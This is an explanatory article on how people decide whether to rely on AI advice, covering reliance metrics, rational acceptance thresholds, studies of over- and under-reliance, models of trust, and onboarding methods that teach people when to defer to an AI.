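# People who choose whether to rely on AI advice

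## The setting: an AI advises and a person decides

In AI-advised decision making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person, who is free to accept or ignore it, makes the final decision. Doctors work this way with diagnostic tools, judges with risk scores at bail hearings, and lenders and recruiters with systems that rate applicants. Researchers study when people should follow the AI, when they do, and how training, displays or the design of the AI itself can improve the final decisions.

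At Penda Health's primary care clinics in Nairobi, for example, much of the care comes from clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to consult. Penda has built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic medical record. The tool uses OpenAI's model GPT-4o. According to OpenAI, it runs in the background of every visit, receives the clinician's notes at key points and returns feedback if the notes call for it. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a clinical officer named Njeri describes hearing a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She says she would have missed it on any other day, and she credits the tool, which double-checks her work. A specialist confirmed that the infant had a heart defect.

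Clinicians can also reject the advice, and many do. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial in 16 of the clinics, during which an expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts, its most severe warnings. The panel rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them. Of the 1,000 alerts, clinicians followed 195 fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all.

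### The choice in formal terms

Each case has a true answer *y*, which nobody knows yet. The AI adviser receives an input *x* (in Nairobi, the typed notes) and sends a message *m*, which contains a recommended answer and perhaps a confidence figure or an explanation. The final decision-maker considers *m* and whatever else she knows about the case, then either adopts the AI's answer or gives her own, *h*. Her choice is the final decision *d*. A loss function ℓ(*d*, *y*) measures how bad each error is, so a missed heart defect can count more than a needless referral. The team loss is the average of ℓ over many cases. If all errors are equally bad, team accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right, is a sufficient measure.

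Reliance means acting on the AI's recommendation. A person's reliance policy is the rule she uses to decide when to do so, whether or not she could put it into words. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) treats trust as an attitude toward the whole system that is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. For example, a clinician in a hurry may follow a tool she distrusts. The two-way choice between *m* and *h* is a simplification that doesn't fit the 573 partly followed alerts, but most of the research uses it because it makes reliance measurable.

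Learning to defer reverses the arrangement by having an algorithm decide who handles each case. As *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) defines it, a policy called a router uses the input to choose between the model's own prediction and an expert, whose answer is then used unchanged. The modern version goes back to 2020, when, according to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), Mozannar and Sontag formalized the predictor and the "rejector" that hands cases over as one joint problem. Under the ideal rule in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026), the system defers when the person's chance of being right, given the input *x*, is greater than the model's confidence in its top answer. The person handles only a fraction of the cases, usually a small one, and has no say over the rest. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) describes a hybrid in which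 the router can also send cases to human experts who receive AI guidance.

### Why a person keeps the choice

Automatic routing saves labor, but the usual reason to leave the choice to people is accountability. Schoeffer and colleagues note that in high-stakes fields the expert bears responsibility for the decision, and it would be odd to hold a doctor responsible for a diagnosis she had no power to change. The law is another reason. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard or override its output. Under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, this requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

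A third reason is that people often have information the AI lacks. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* asks how a person could outperform an ideal predictor, one that assigns every possible answer its true probability given *x*. If her answer carried no information beyond *x*, her chance of being right would be a weighted average of those probabilities, which cannot exceed the probability of the predictor's top answer. So she can do better only if she has information that *x* leaves out, or if the actual AI falls short of the ideal. Both are common. For example, AI Consult works from notes, so it can miss what a clinician hears when listening to a patient's chest.

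A router that learned from past cases has little information about failures nobody anticipated, whereas a person may notice that the situation is unusual. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but errs on snowy landscapes, so experienced photographers override it there.

None of this guarantees more accurate decisions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that in many studies the person and the AI together do worse than the AI alone.

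### A hundred cases

Suppose a clinician and an AI each judge whether the same 100 patients need a referral. Working alone, the clinician gets 80 right and the AI gets 85. Both are right about the same 70 patients.

| Cases | Clinician alone | AI | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | right | right | either |
| 15 | wrong | right | adopt the AI's answer |
| 10 | right | wrong | keep her own answer |
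| 5 | wrong | wrong | neither helps |

With yes-or-no answers, the clinician and the AI disagree on exactly the 25 cases where only one of them is right. If the clinician always follows the AI, the team gets 85 cases right. If she tosses a coin at every disagreement, she picks the right answer in half of the 25 on average, and the team gets 70 + 12.5 = 82.5, which is worse than always following the AI. If she picks the right answer at every disagreement, the team gets 95, which is the maximum because both are wrong on the other 5.

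The clinician can therefore add at most 10 correct cases, raising the total from 85 to 95. Each override of a wrong recommendation gains a case and each override of a right one loses a case, so overriding helps only if more than half of her overrides are correct. If she overrode at random among the disagreements, she would be correct 40% of the time. She needs some way to tell the cases apart, which a general sense that the AI is fallible does not give her.

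### Scoring reliance

Over-reliance means relying on the AI when one's own judgment would do better, and under-reliance means not relying on it when the AI would do better. Clinicians often under-relied on the Nairobi alerts. The panel judged 716 of the 1,000 decisions to follow or not follow the advice clinically unjustified. At most 82 of those involved advice the panel had not rated safe and appropriate, so at least 634 involved good advice. Clinicians fully followed only 195 alerts in total, so in at least 439 cases they unjustifiably followed good advice only in part or not at all.

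But "would do better" can mean two things, which Fok and Weld distinguish. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate when the person accepts advice that turns out to be correct and rejects advice that turns out to be wrong. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate when she accepts advice from an AI that, given the information available, she could expect to outperform her, whether or not the advice turns out to be correct.

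Outcome grading is easy to apply, which probably explains its popularity, but it produces strange results. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications with identical details and identical AI recommendations. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Under outcome grading, a lender who followed the advice both times relied on it appropriately once and inappropriately once, although the lender had no way to tell the cases apart. Or suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. When the AI errs, following its advice counts as inappropriate reliance.

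A perfect outcome grade doesn't guarantee good decisions either. In another example, Avery is 80% accurate at classifying images into 1,000 categories, Blake is 50% accurate and the AI is only 10% accurate, but its explanations let both people see at once whether it is right. They accept its correct answers and otherwise classify the images themselves. Both have near-perfect outcome-graded reliance, but Avery's team accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% and Blake's is 55%.

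Researchers do not agree on which cases to count, either. In a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found ten that scored every case by whether people accepted correct advice and rejected incorrect advice. Another ten counted only cases where the person's initial answer and the AI's differed in correctness. The argument for the narrower count, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also makes, is that when the two already agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on herself. (The last two experiments used a scheme built around the AI's beneficial or harmful influence on the decision.)

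The choice matters even in the hundred cases above. The clinician who tosses a coin makes 17.5 errors on average. In 7.5 of them she rejects a correct recommendation. In the other 10 she ends up with the AI's wrong answer. She had the right answer herself in 5 of those, and both were wrong from the start in the other 5. If all 10 count as over-reliance, it looks like her main problem, yet she would make fewer errors by following the AI every time. Guo and colleagues find the same contradiction in published experiments. Teams perform worse than the AI alone, which suggests they rely on it too little, but most of the lost accuracy comes from accepting bad advice, which conventional scoring labels over-reliance.

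Strategy grading avoids these verdicts but doesn't settle what information should go into the expectation. If the clinician knows only that the AI gets 85 cases right and she gets 80, her best strategy is always to follow the AI, and the team can't do better than the AI alone. To get closer to 95, she has to base each decision on something about the individual case: its features, the AI's answer, or an explanation that lets her check that answer.

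### Why an acceptance rate is not enough

Schoeffer and colleagues show that a simpler measure, how often people accept the AI's advice, reveals little about how accurate their decisions are. Suppose an AI is right in 7 of 10 yes-or-no cases and a person follows it in 7 of 10. She gets all 10 right if she overrides the 3 wrong recommendations, but only 4 if she overrides 3 correct ones. A 70% acceptance rate is therefore compatible with accuracy anywhere from 40% to 100%.

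In general, for an AI with accuracy *p* above one half and a person who accepts a share *A* of its recommendations, their result amounts to this:

lowest accuracy = |*p* + *A* − 1|, highest accuracy = 1 − |*p* − *A*|

A person who cannot tell good recommendations from bad has an average accuracy of *Ap* + (1 − *A*)(1 − *p*), which is 58% in the example. This accuracy rises with *A* but never exceeds *p*. An intervention can therefore raise accuracy just by making people follow the advice more often, even if they get no better at judging it.

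The perfect chooser in the hundred cases accepts 90 recommendations, made up of the 75 on which she and the AI agree and the 15 where only the AI is right. Another clinician could also accept 90 but override 10 correct recommendations, and so score 75 instead of 95. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest thinking of over-reliance as an acceptance rate above the AI's accuracy. By that standard even the perfect chooser over-relies, since she accepts 90% of the recommendations and the AI is 85% accurate. The standard fits someone who might detect every AI error better than someone who shares some of those errors.

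### Relying at the wrong rate and relying in the wrong cases

Guo and colleagues offer a way to separate these problems. They define the reliance level, γ, as the probability that the decision-maker follows the AI when its answer differs from her initial one. They then compare her with an imaginary rational decision-maker who knows how often she and the AI are each right in each kind of case and who, like her, must pick one of the two answers.

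Four quantities do the work. The baseline *R*₀ is the score from always following whichever party is better overall. The benchmark *R* is the rational decision-maker's score when she uses all the information in each case, and Δ = *R* − *R*₀ is the most that combining the two parties can add. *B* is what the real person scores. The last, *R*ᵐ, is the best score possible for someone held to the real person's reliance level but free to choose the cases perfectly. The shortfall then divides in two:

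reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (*R*ᵐ − *B*) / Δ

In the hundred cases, assume that the available information is enough to tell who is right. Then *R*₀ is 85, *R* is 95, Δ is 10, and the appropriate reliance level is 15 of 25, or 60%. Suppose a clinician follows the AI in 20 of the 25 disagreements. Her best possible score at that rate is 90, which she would get by following it in all 15 cases where it is right and in 5 where it is wrong. Suppose she actually follows it in 13 of the 15 and in 7 of the other 10, and scores 86. Her reliance loss is 0.5 and her discrimination loss is 0.4. A colleague who follows the AI in exactly 15 disagreements, chosen at random, has no reliance loss, but she scores 83 on average, a discrimination loss of 1.2. She would have done better by always following the AI.

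But the appropriate level depends on the information available. If nothing in the 25 disagreements indicates who is right, the rational policy is to follow the AI in all of them, and the appropriate level rises from 60% to 100%. This makes the benchmark hard to estimate from real data, where nearly every case is unique. Guo and colleagues' main estimate treats the outcomes in the data as fully predictable from the case details, which overstates how well a rational decision-maker would do and can therefore overstate the losses of real ones. They report that their conclusions held under a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases.

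Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that the AI's explanations failed to help because they made people over-rely on it. Participants did follow the AI more often than the benchmark recommends, but correcting that rate alone would have improved their results very little. Nearly all the loss was discrimination loss, which means they accepted the AI's answers on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues infer that explanations should help people recognize where the AI is likely to fail, and that adjusting people's overall trust in its accuracy would help much less.

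## How people decide whether to rely on the AI

Following an AI's advice saves work, which matters to a clinician with a full waiting room. A rational decision-maker would weigh that saving against the risk of error, and a short calculation shows when to accept the advice. Experiments show where people's choices differ from that calculation, and statistical models can predict some of those choices.

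### The rational threshold

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, consider a person who can either accept the AI's answer at no cost or solve the case herself at an effort cost λ. (This is a separate paper from their experiment with law school admission questions.) A correct final decision is worth 1 and a wrong one costs β. If she solves the case, she is right with probability *a*. The AI is right with probability *p*, which she reads off its stated confidence. Her expected payoffs are:

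accept: *p* − (1 − *p*)β

solve: *a* − (1 − *a*)β − λ

Accepting is at least as good as solving when the first amount is no smaller than the second. Adding β to both sides and dividing by 1 + β gives the threshold:

accept if *p* ≥ *a* − λ/(1 + β)

A person who never errs has *a* = 1. If λ = 0.5 and β = 1, her threshold is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. She should accept advice that has a one in four chance of being wrong, because checking it takes away half the value of a correct decision. If she is right only 80% of the time, the threshold falls to 0.55. If the AI then reports 60% confidence, accepting is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and solving is worth 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.1, so she should accept, even though she would be right more often on her own.

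Reliance that lowers team accuracy is therefore not always a mistake, although a researcher who scores only accuracy will count it as one. The effort term matters less as the penalty for errors grows. With β = 9, the same person's threshold is 0.75, close to her own accuracy of 0.8. If the effort term is zero, the rule is to go with whoever is more likely to be right.

Bansal and colleagues assume that the person is equally accurate on every case and that the AI's stated confidence matches its real accuracy. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. A clinician may diagnose coughs more accurately than rashes, so her threshold for accepting the AI's advice should vary by case. And if an AI reports 90% confidence on cases where it is right 60% of the time, even a person who applies her threshold without error will accept advice she should have checked.

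### Confidence and agreement

People rely on AI more when they are less sure of their own answer. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced trivia players teamed up with 16 AI agents, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one part of the game, a team gave its own answer, saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AI teammates, and then chose a final answer. Teams had no answer or doubted their own about half the time, and in 96.3% of those cases they adopted an AI answer.

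The teams used their AI teammates' advice well. Across 1,440 decisions, the teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time, but the teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Even someone who always picked the better of the two AI answers would have scored 77.6%. Gor and colleagues put over-reliance at 1.7% of opportunities and under-reliance at 3.9%.

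Under-reliance was far higher when one AI teammate repeated the team's own mistake and the other gave the correct answer. Teams then failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. But two matching answers are often better evidence than one. The 64.5% covers only cases in which the matching answers were wrong, so it doesn't show that teams would have done better by ignoring agreement.

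Players made little use of the AI's confidence scores, even though the rational threshold depends on them. One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted what teams relied on when they revised an answer. Agreement between the AI teammates accounted for 54.8% of decisions, the players' own knowledge for 35.0%, explanations for 4.4% and confidence scores for 2.2%. The players had good reason to disregard the scores, because when people and AI disagreed, picking the answer by stated confidence did little better than chance.

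In another part of the game, an AI teammate could buzz in and answer for the team without anyone reviewing its answer. A wrong answer could cost points and shut the team out of the question. Teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game, and Gor and colleagues compared 387 decisions about muting with the choices of an imaginary team that knew in advance how each AI would perform. Only 9% of the mutings came at the best moment, while 73% came too late and 18% came too early, by an average of 9.8 questions in a 20-question game. Perfect foresight is a harsh standard, since a real team learns that an AI is unreliable only by watching it fail. Eight of the nine teams still gained points by muting.

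### First impressions and base rates

Early experience with an AI can have a lasting effect on whether people rely on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* cites earlier experiments in which people over-relied on an AI after a good first impression, and in which people who overestimated their own ability under-relied. In an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes preferred human judgment, even though the algorithm was more accurate on average. Steyvers and Kumar, in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, note that participants in such experiments chose only once and never learned how their choice turned out. They may have thought less of the algorithm because of its errors without realizing that they would make more themselves.

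People also make errors because of base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 women have breast cancer, and that a mammogram detects 8 of them but also wrongly flags 99 of the other 990. Only 8 of the 107 women with a positive result, or about 7%, have cancer. Even physicians sometimes estimate this chance at 80%, which is the test's detection rate. An AI's alerts for a rare disease will likewise often be wrong, even if the AI is good.

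*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* reports an experiment in which 46 laypeople classified fictitious patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue, after reading that dengue was very rare in Europe. Each participant judged 60 cases with each of two AI tools, both of which were right on exactly half of the cases. One tool diagnosed dengue too often because dengue was heavily overrepresented in its training data.

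Participants who started out wrong switched to correct advice 55% of the time on average with the balanced tool, but only 12% of the time with the skewed tool. Yet the skewed tool's advice still doubled the odds that they would choose dengue over a cold, compared with the balanced tool's advice, and over time even the answers they gave before seeing any advice shifted toward dengue. Some of the under-reliance was probably reasonable. A person who has just read that dengue is very rare should doubt a tool that keeps diagnosing it, even if this means rejecting some correct diagnoses.

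### Choosing an adviser by its reasons

Much of the advice people seek can't be scored against a correct answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan et al., 2026) examined whether, in such cases, people prefer an adviser that shares their conclusions or one that shares their values. The 121 participants first completed a questionnaire that measured what they each valued most. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work, with replies from three AI advisers. For each dilemma, they chose the adviser they would want to ask.

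| Adviser | Recommended option | Argued from | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees on both | the one the participant's values favor | the participant's values | 31% |
| Agrees on the decision only | the one the participant's values favor | the competing value | 29% |
| Agrees on the reasons only | the opposite one | the participant's values | 40% |

The most popular adviser used the participant's own values to argue for the opposite of the option the participant favored. This preference is milder than it looks, because two advisers recommended the favored option and split its supporters. Together those two received 60% of the choices, compared with the 67% expected if people picked at random. The two advisers that argued from the participant's values received 71%, compared with the same 67%. Park and colleagues inferred the favored option from the questionnaire, so some participants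 may have leaned the other way on a particular dilemma.

The adviser that agreed only on the reasons lost its lead when participants imagined giving the advisers new tasks, such as replying to a hostile public comment or screening job candidates. Many participants wanted no AI at all for these tasks. The share who chose none of the advisers was 12% for consulting one, 27% for letting one draft a message and 38% for letting one act on their behalf. The questions about consulting and acting covered the same six tasks, so different tasks cannot explain the rise from 12% to 38%. An opposing view carries little risk while the person still makes the decision, which may be why people welcome it in an adviser but not in an AI that acts without review.

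### Models fitted to behavior

These tendencies aren't enough to predict what a particular person will do on the next case, so researchers fit statistical models to records of people's choices. Li, Lu and Yin (2023) use a hidden Markov model in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They assume that a person is always in one of a few unobserved states, each with its own probability of accepting advice, and may move to another state after each case. Her background and the first case determine which state she is likely to start in. Later moves depend on the current case and on whether her last decision to accept or reject the advice was right.

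Li and colleagues fitted the model to decisions by 245 people, who judged from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant saw 20 profiles with an AI recommendation, which was right for 15 of them, and learned the correct answer after every decision. Participants gained 10 points for a correct decision and lost either 5 or 20 points for a wrong one, depending on their group. The model requires the details of each case, every acceptance or rejection and its result, and a survey of the participant's background.

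Li and colleagues trained the model on four-fifths of the participants and tested it on the rest, rotating the groups. It predicted individual choices better than five alternatives, including a cost-benefit model based on an idea similar to the rational threshold. However, the cost-benefit model was a poor approximation of a rational person because it assessed the AI using only its past record, not the profile in question. Feedback from the previous case was more useful for predicting choices than the details of the current one.

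The fitted model has three states, which Li and colleagues call low, medium and high trust. Among people in the high state who had just accepted a recommendation, the chance of staying there was about 15 percentage points higher if the recommendation had been right than if it had been wrong. But correct advice did little to move people to a higher state, and only when they had rejected it. Li and colleagues ranked the states by how often people in them accepted advice, so "trust" here summarizes behavior and is not a measured attitude. The model may fail where feedback is slow, as it often is in medicine.

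Other models treat different quantities as hidden. *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics* (Williams, Yuh and Jain, 2023) tracks both a person's trust and their self-confidence, using data from 340 participants. *Mix and Match* treats the population as a mixture of several types of decision-maker and infers each type's pattern of reliance from limited data. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) models how different forms of assistance change people's decisions, and its model also predicts behavior well from little data.

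Tejeda and colleagues (2022) built a cognitive model that infers a person's reliance policy from her choices. Inferring the policy requires many decisions in which people are free to use the AI selectively. According to Steyvers and Kumar's summary, reliance depended on the person's own confidence, the AI's stated confidence and the AI's overall performance, and it came close to the optimal strategy. Experiments in which people choose once give a much less favorable picture. Part of the difference may be that laboratory tasks are often simple enough for people to learn quickly when to rely on the AI.

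### Generalizing from one answer to another

Outside the laboratory, people often get no feedback on whether the AI was right. Steyvers and Kumar describe evidence that people can still judge an adviser by its performance on cases where they are confident of the answer. This works only if the AI's performance on cases a person finds easy predicts its performance on the rest.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make such inferences. They define the human generalization function as a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly, after she has seen its answer to another. In their survey, people estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then estimated again. The survey produced 18,972 examples from 79 tasks.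 For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were likely to produce a change.

BERT, a small language model trained on the survey data, scored 0.81 at predicting whether a belief would change, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A baseline that used only whether the observed answer was correct scored 0.60. People also reacted more to wrong answers. Over random pairs of questions, the average predicted chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

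A more capable model can do worse if people generalize wrongly about it. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user sees that the first model is limited and gives it only arithmetic. She concludes that the second is good at all mathematics and gives it all three kinds of question. If the three kinds are equally common, the first model answers every question it gets correctly, and the second answers two-thirds correctly. The second still produces twice as many correct answers, so it is the worse choice only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

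The researchers found signs of this effect in eight real models. They scored how well people's predicted beliefs matched each model's actual answers, counting wrong answers more heavily for users who demand more confidence before they use a model. GPT-4 scored best for users who require 50% confidence but worst for users who require 99%, with 0.379 against 0.392 for the small model Alpaca. The gap is narrow, and the beliefs came from BERT's predictions, not from people deciding what to use a model for. The result is therefore stronger evidence that overconfidence can cancel out greater ability than evidence of how the models rank.

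GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, but even those still have uneven abilities. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each to pass a family, the five averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. The exam was built from questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong, so these figures don't describe error rates in ordinary use.

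A person who tries one of these questions on a leading model will almost always see a correct answer. If she concludes that she can rely on the model for that kind of question, she will be wrong for about one family in seven. If she sees a wrong answer, she may be too quick to distrust the model on similar questions. Among the top 12 models, most of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four variants, and failing one variant was only weakly related to failing the others. Some methods for teaching reliance assume that people judge a new question by the most similar one they remember. Someone who did that here would often rely on the model too much or too little. She also may not be able to tell from an answer's wording that it is wrong. OpenAI's models expressed doubt in only 7% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, Google's in 14% and Anthropic's in 39%.

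A person's own sense of difficulty is an even worse guide to what the AI will get right. The people who tried the questions did best on those about images and worst on mathematical ones, and the models did the reverse. Across 19 types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. The two groups answered partly different sets of questions, so only the ordering is comparable. A user impressed by a model's logic may therefore trust it too much when it counts objects in a photograph, or may wrongly doubt its logic after seeing it miscount.

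*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people rely less on an AI that fails at easy tasks. In the study, 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, with one, three or five errors on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a $0.50 reward for each success. Winning bidders paid a randomly drawn price instead of their own bid, so it made sense for participants to bid exactly what the chance was worth to them.

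Average bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. If the tool kept succeeding at the rates participants had seen, using it would be worth $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. The bids were below these values, and they fell by only 6 cents while the value fell by 20. The effort of writing a prompt could explain low bids, but if that effort is the same each time, it would lower all three equally. Participants may have been reluctant to draw strong conclusions from ten examples, which would be sensible.

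Participants bid about the same whether the AI made errors on easy diagrams ($0.23 on average) or hard ones ($0.25), and the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment was large enough to detect a difference of about 5 cents, so it could have missed a smaller one. Errors on easy diagrams did lower participants' ratings of how useful they expected AI to be. This agrees with earlier studies in which people judged a system less accurate if it failed at something easy, and it is another case where people's attitudes toward AI did not match their reliance on it.

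Anthis and colleagues suggest that whether people rely on a tool depends on how clearly they can see where it fails. People rely on calculators without hesitation because they know what calculators can do, even though those abilities are nothing like a person's. In the diagram experiment, the errors followed a simple pattern in both conditions. The failures in Humanity's First Exam are much harder to anticipate, because a model may answer three versions of a question correctly every time and get the fourth wrong.

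## The case for teaching people when to rely

If people rely on an AI in the wrong cases because they don't know where it fails, training could teach them this before they start using it. Researchers call such training onboarding. In MIT News' *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant*, Hussein Mozannar, who develops onboarding methods, says that nearly every other tool comes with some kind of tutorial but AI tools usually don't. His colleague David Sontag expects that doctors who make treatment decisions with AI will first have to take such training.

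In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) argue for onboarding by comparing it with learning to defer, in which a router assigns each case to the AI or the expert. The router depends on what a particular expert gets right, so developers have to retrain it for every new expert. Onboarding leaves the AI unchanged and teaches each new expert when to rely on it, given her own abilities. She also makes every final decision, so she can adjust when a rush of patients makes her judgment less accurate, and she may notice errors that nobody expected.

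That last advantage is the least certain, because a person who keeps the choice has the chance to catch a new kind of failure but may not take it. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people relied on a model more when the cases differed from its training data, even though it performed worse on those cases.

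### How a lesson carries over to new cases

No course can cover every case, so a teacher needs some idea of how people generalize. Mozannar and colleagues draw on cognitive science research suggesting that people decide by recalling similar experiences. They assume that the learner is an expert and that training changes only how she decides when to rely on the AI, not her skill at the task.

She starts with a prior, *g*₀, which is the policy she would follow without any teaching. One plausible guess is that she relies on the AI whenever her own chance of error seems higher than the AI's overall error rate. Each lesson *i* then gives her an example *z*ᵢ, a choice *r*ᵢ (1 for relying on the AI, 0 for deciding herself) and a radius γᵢ, which sets how similar another case must be before the lesson applies. If *K* measures similarity, the lessons that apply to a new case *z* are:

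*B*(*z*) = all lessons *i* for which *K*(*z*, *z*ᵢ) > γᵢ

If no lesson applies, she falls back on her prior. If several apply and disagree, she weights each by its similarity to the case and follows the side with the larger total. Suppose a case has a similarity of 0.9 to an example that taught her to rely on the AI, and of 0.6 and 0.5 to two examples that taught her not to. The total against relying is 1.1, compared with 0.9 in favor, so she decides for herself, even though the closest example taught her to rely on the AI.

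Nobody can observe a person's sense of similarity directly, so Mozannar and colleagues suggest approximating it with embeddings. These are the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent cases, with similar cases close together. Embeddings can mislead, since two X-rays that are close together for the network may look quite different to a radiologist.

### Choosing what to teach

The designer needs a set of past cases with known answers, and a label for each that records who should decide it:

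*r*ᵢ = 1 if the person's expected loss on case *i* is at least as large as the AI's, and 0 otherwise

When the clinician and the AI are both right or both wrong, the case gets the label "rely". In the hundred cases from earlier, 90 would get that label, including the 70 that both get right and the 5 that both get wrong. Only the 10 that the clinician alone gets right would get the label "decide yourself".

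A greedy algorithm then builds the course one lesson at a time. It simulates the learner's decisions, tries each remaining example with each possible radius, and adds the pair that lowers the team loss most. It considers only radii that reach exactly to another case in the data, so the number of options is finite. A wide radius makes a lesson useful more often but is likely to include cases where its advice is wrong. The consistency condition limits this by requiring at least a fraction α of the cases within the radius to have the same label as the example.

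Setting α = 1 allows no exceptions, so a lesson built around one of the 10 "decide yourself" cases could not extend to any of the other 90, even though the choice makes no difference for most of them. In simulations, dropping the condition (α = 0) let the algorithm reach high accuracy with fewer examples.

But α = 1 is what makes a guarantee possible. Let *D*ₘ be the *m* lessons that the algorithm picks, *D*\* the best possible set of *m* lessons, and *L*(∅) the team loss when the person has only her prior. Then:

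*L*(*D*ₘ) ≤ (1 − 1/*e*) *L*(*D*\*) + (1/*e*) *L*(∅)

The greedy course achieves at least 1 − 1/*e* (about 63%) of the improvement from the best course of the same length. If the prior leads to 20 errors and the best course would cut them to 10, the greedy course leaves at most 13.7.

The proof relies on α = 1, which means that people choose correctly in every case within reach of a lesson. A second lesson that reaches the same case adds nothing there, so a lesson's value never increases as the course grows, a property called submodularity. At each step, adding all *m* lessons in the best set would close the remaining gap, so at least one of them must close at least 1/*m* of it, and the algorithm picks a lesson at least that good. After *m* steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/*m*)ᵐ of its original size, which is always less than 1/*e*.

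The guarantee assumes that the learner adopts exactly the radius the teacher intends. Someone who sees one bad answer about a musician and decides the AI is hopeless on questions about anyone has generalized beyond that radius. The guarantee also applies only to the cases the examples came from. Finding the shortest course that reaches a target on a separate set of cases is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always works.

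Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated learner that met its assumptions. The learner sorted images into ten classes with advice from an AI that was right on 90.5% of them. On its own, the learner was perfect on six classes and guessed on the other four. Four lessons raised team accuracy from 91.0% to 96.3%. Choosing perfectly between the AI and the learner would have given 97.9%, and the best learning-to-defer method they tried gave 97.1%. A person who learns as the model assumes can therefore get close to that method's accuracy with very little teaching.

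### The four steps of a lesson

Mozannar and colleagues built lessons for people who answered questions about short Wikipedia passages and could press a button to let an AI answer instead. The AI was reliable only on some topics. Each lesson began with a test question, which the learner either answered or handed to the AI. She then saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and the recommended choice.

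The third step was meant to convey the radius of the region where the lesson applied. The learner saw two examples, one just inside the region and one at its boundary, where the opposite choice was right. She also saw the ten words that best characterized the region. In the last step she wrote a rule in her own words about when to rely on the AI, and she could consult her rules while answering new questions.

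Writing the rule makes learners think about what the examples have in common and lets the teacher see what they have understood. But learners also have to do the hardest part themselves, which is finding the right rule. An ideal rule named the topic, such as musicians, but some participants wrote more broadly that the AI was good at "people", and only half of all participants drew the right lessons.

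### IntegrAI: finding the rules automatically

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents IntegrAI, a method that finds regions of the data where people rely on an AI wrongly and uses a language model to describe each one in a sentence. In the study's main task, people decided whether a blurred photo of a road contained a traffic light.

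The researchers first studied how people behave without training. Twenty-five participants judged photos alone and then with the AI's help, and the researchers recorded whether they pressed a "Use AI" button. This is a rough measure of reliance, because someone who already agrees with the AI may press the button just to save effort. The study produced 400 photos with both a human answer and a record of reliance. The researchers then trained statistical models on these to estimate what people would have done on the other photos.

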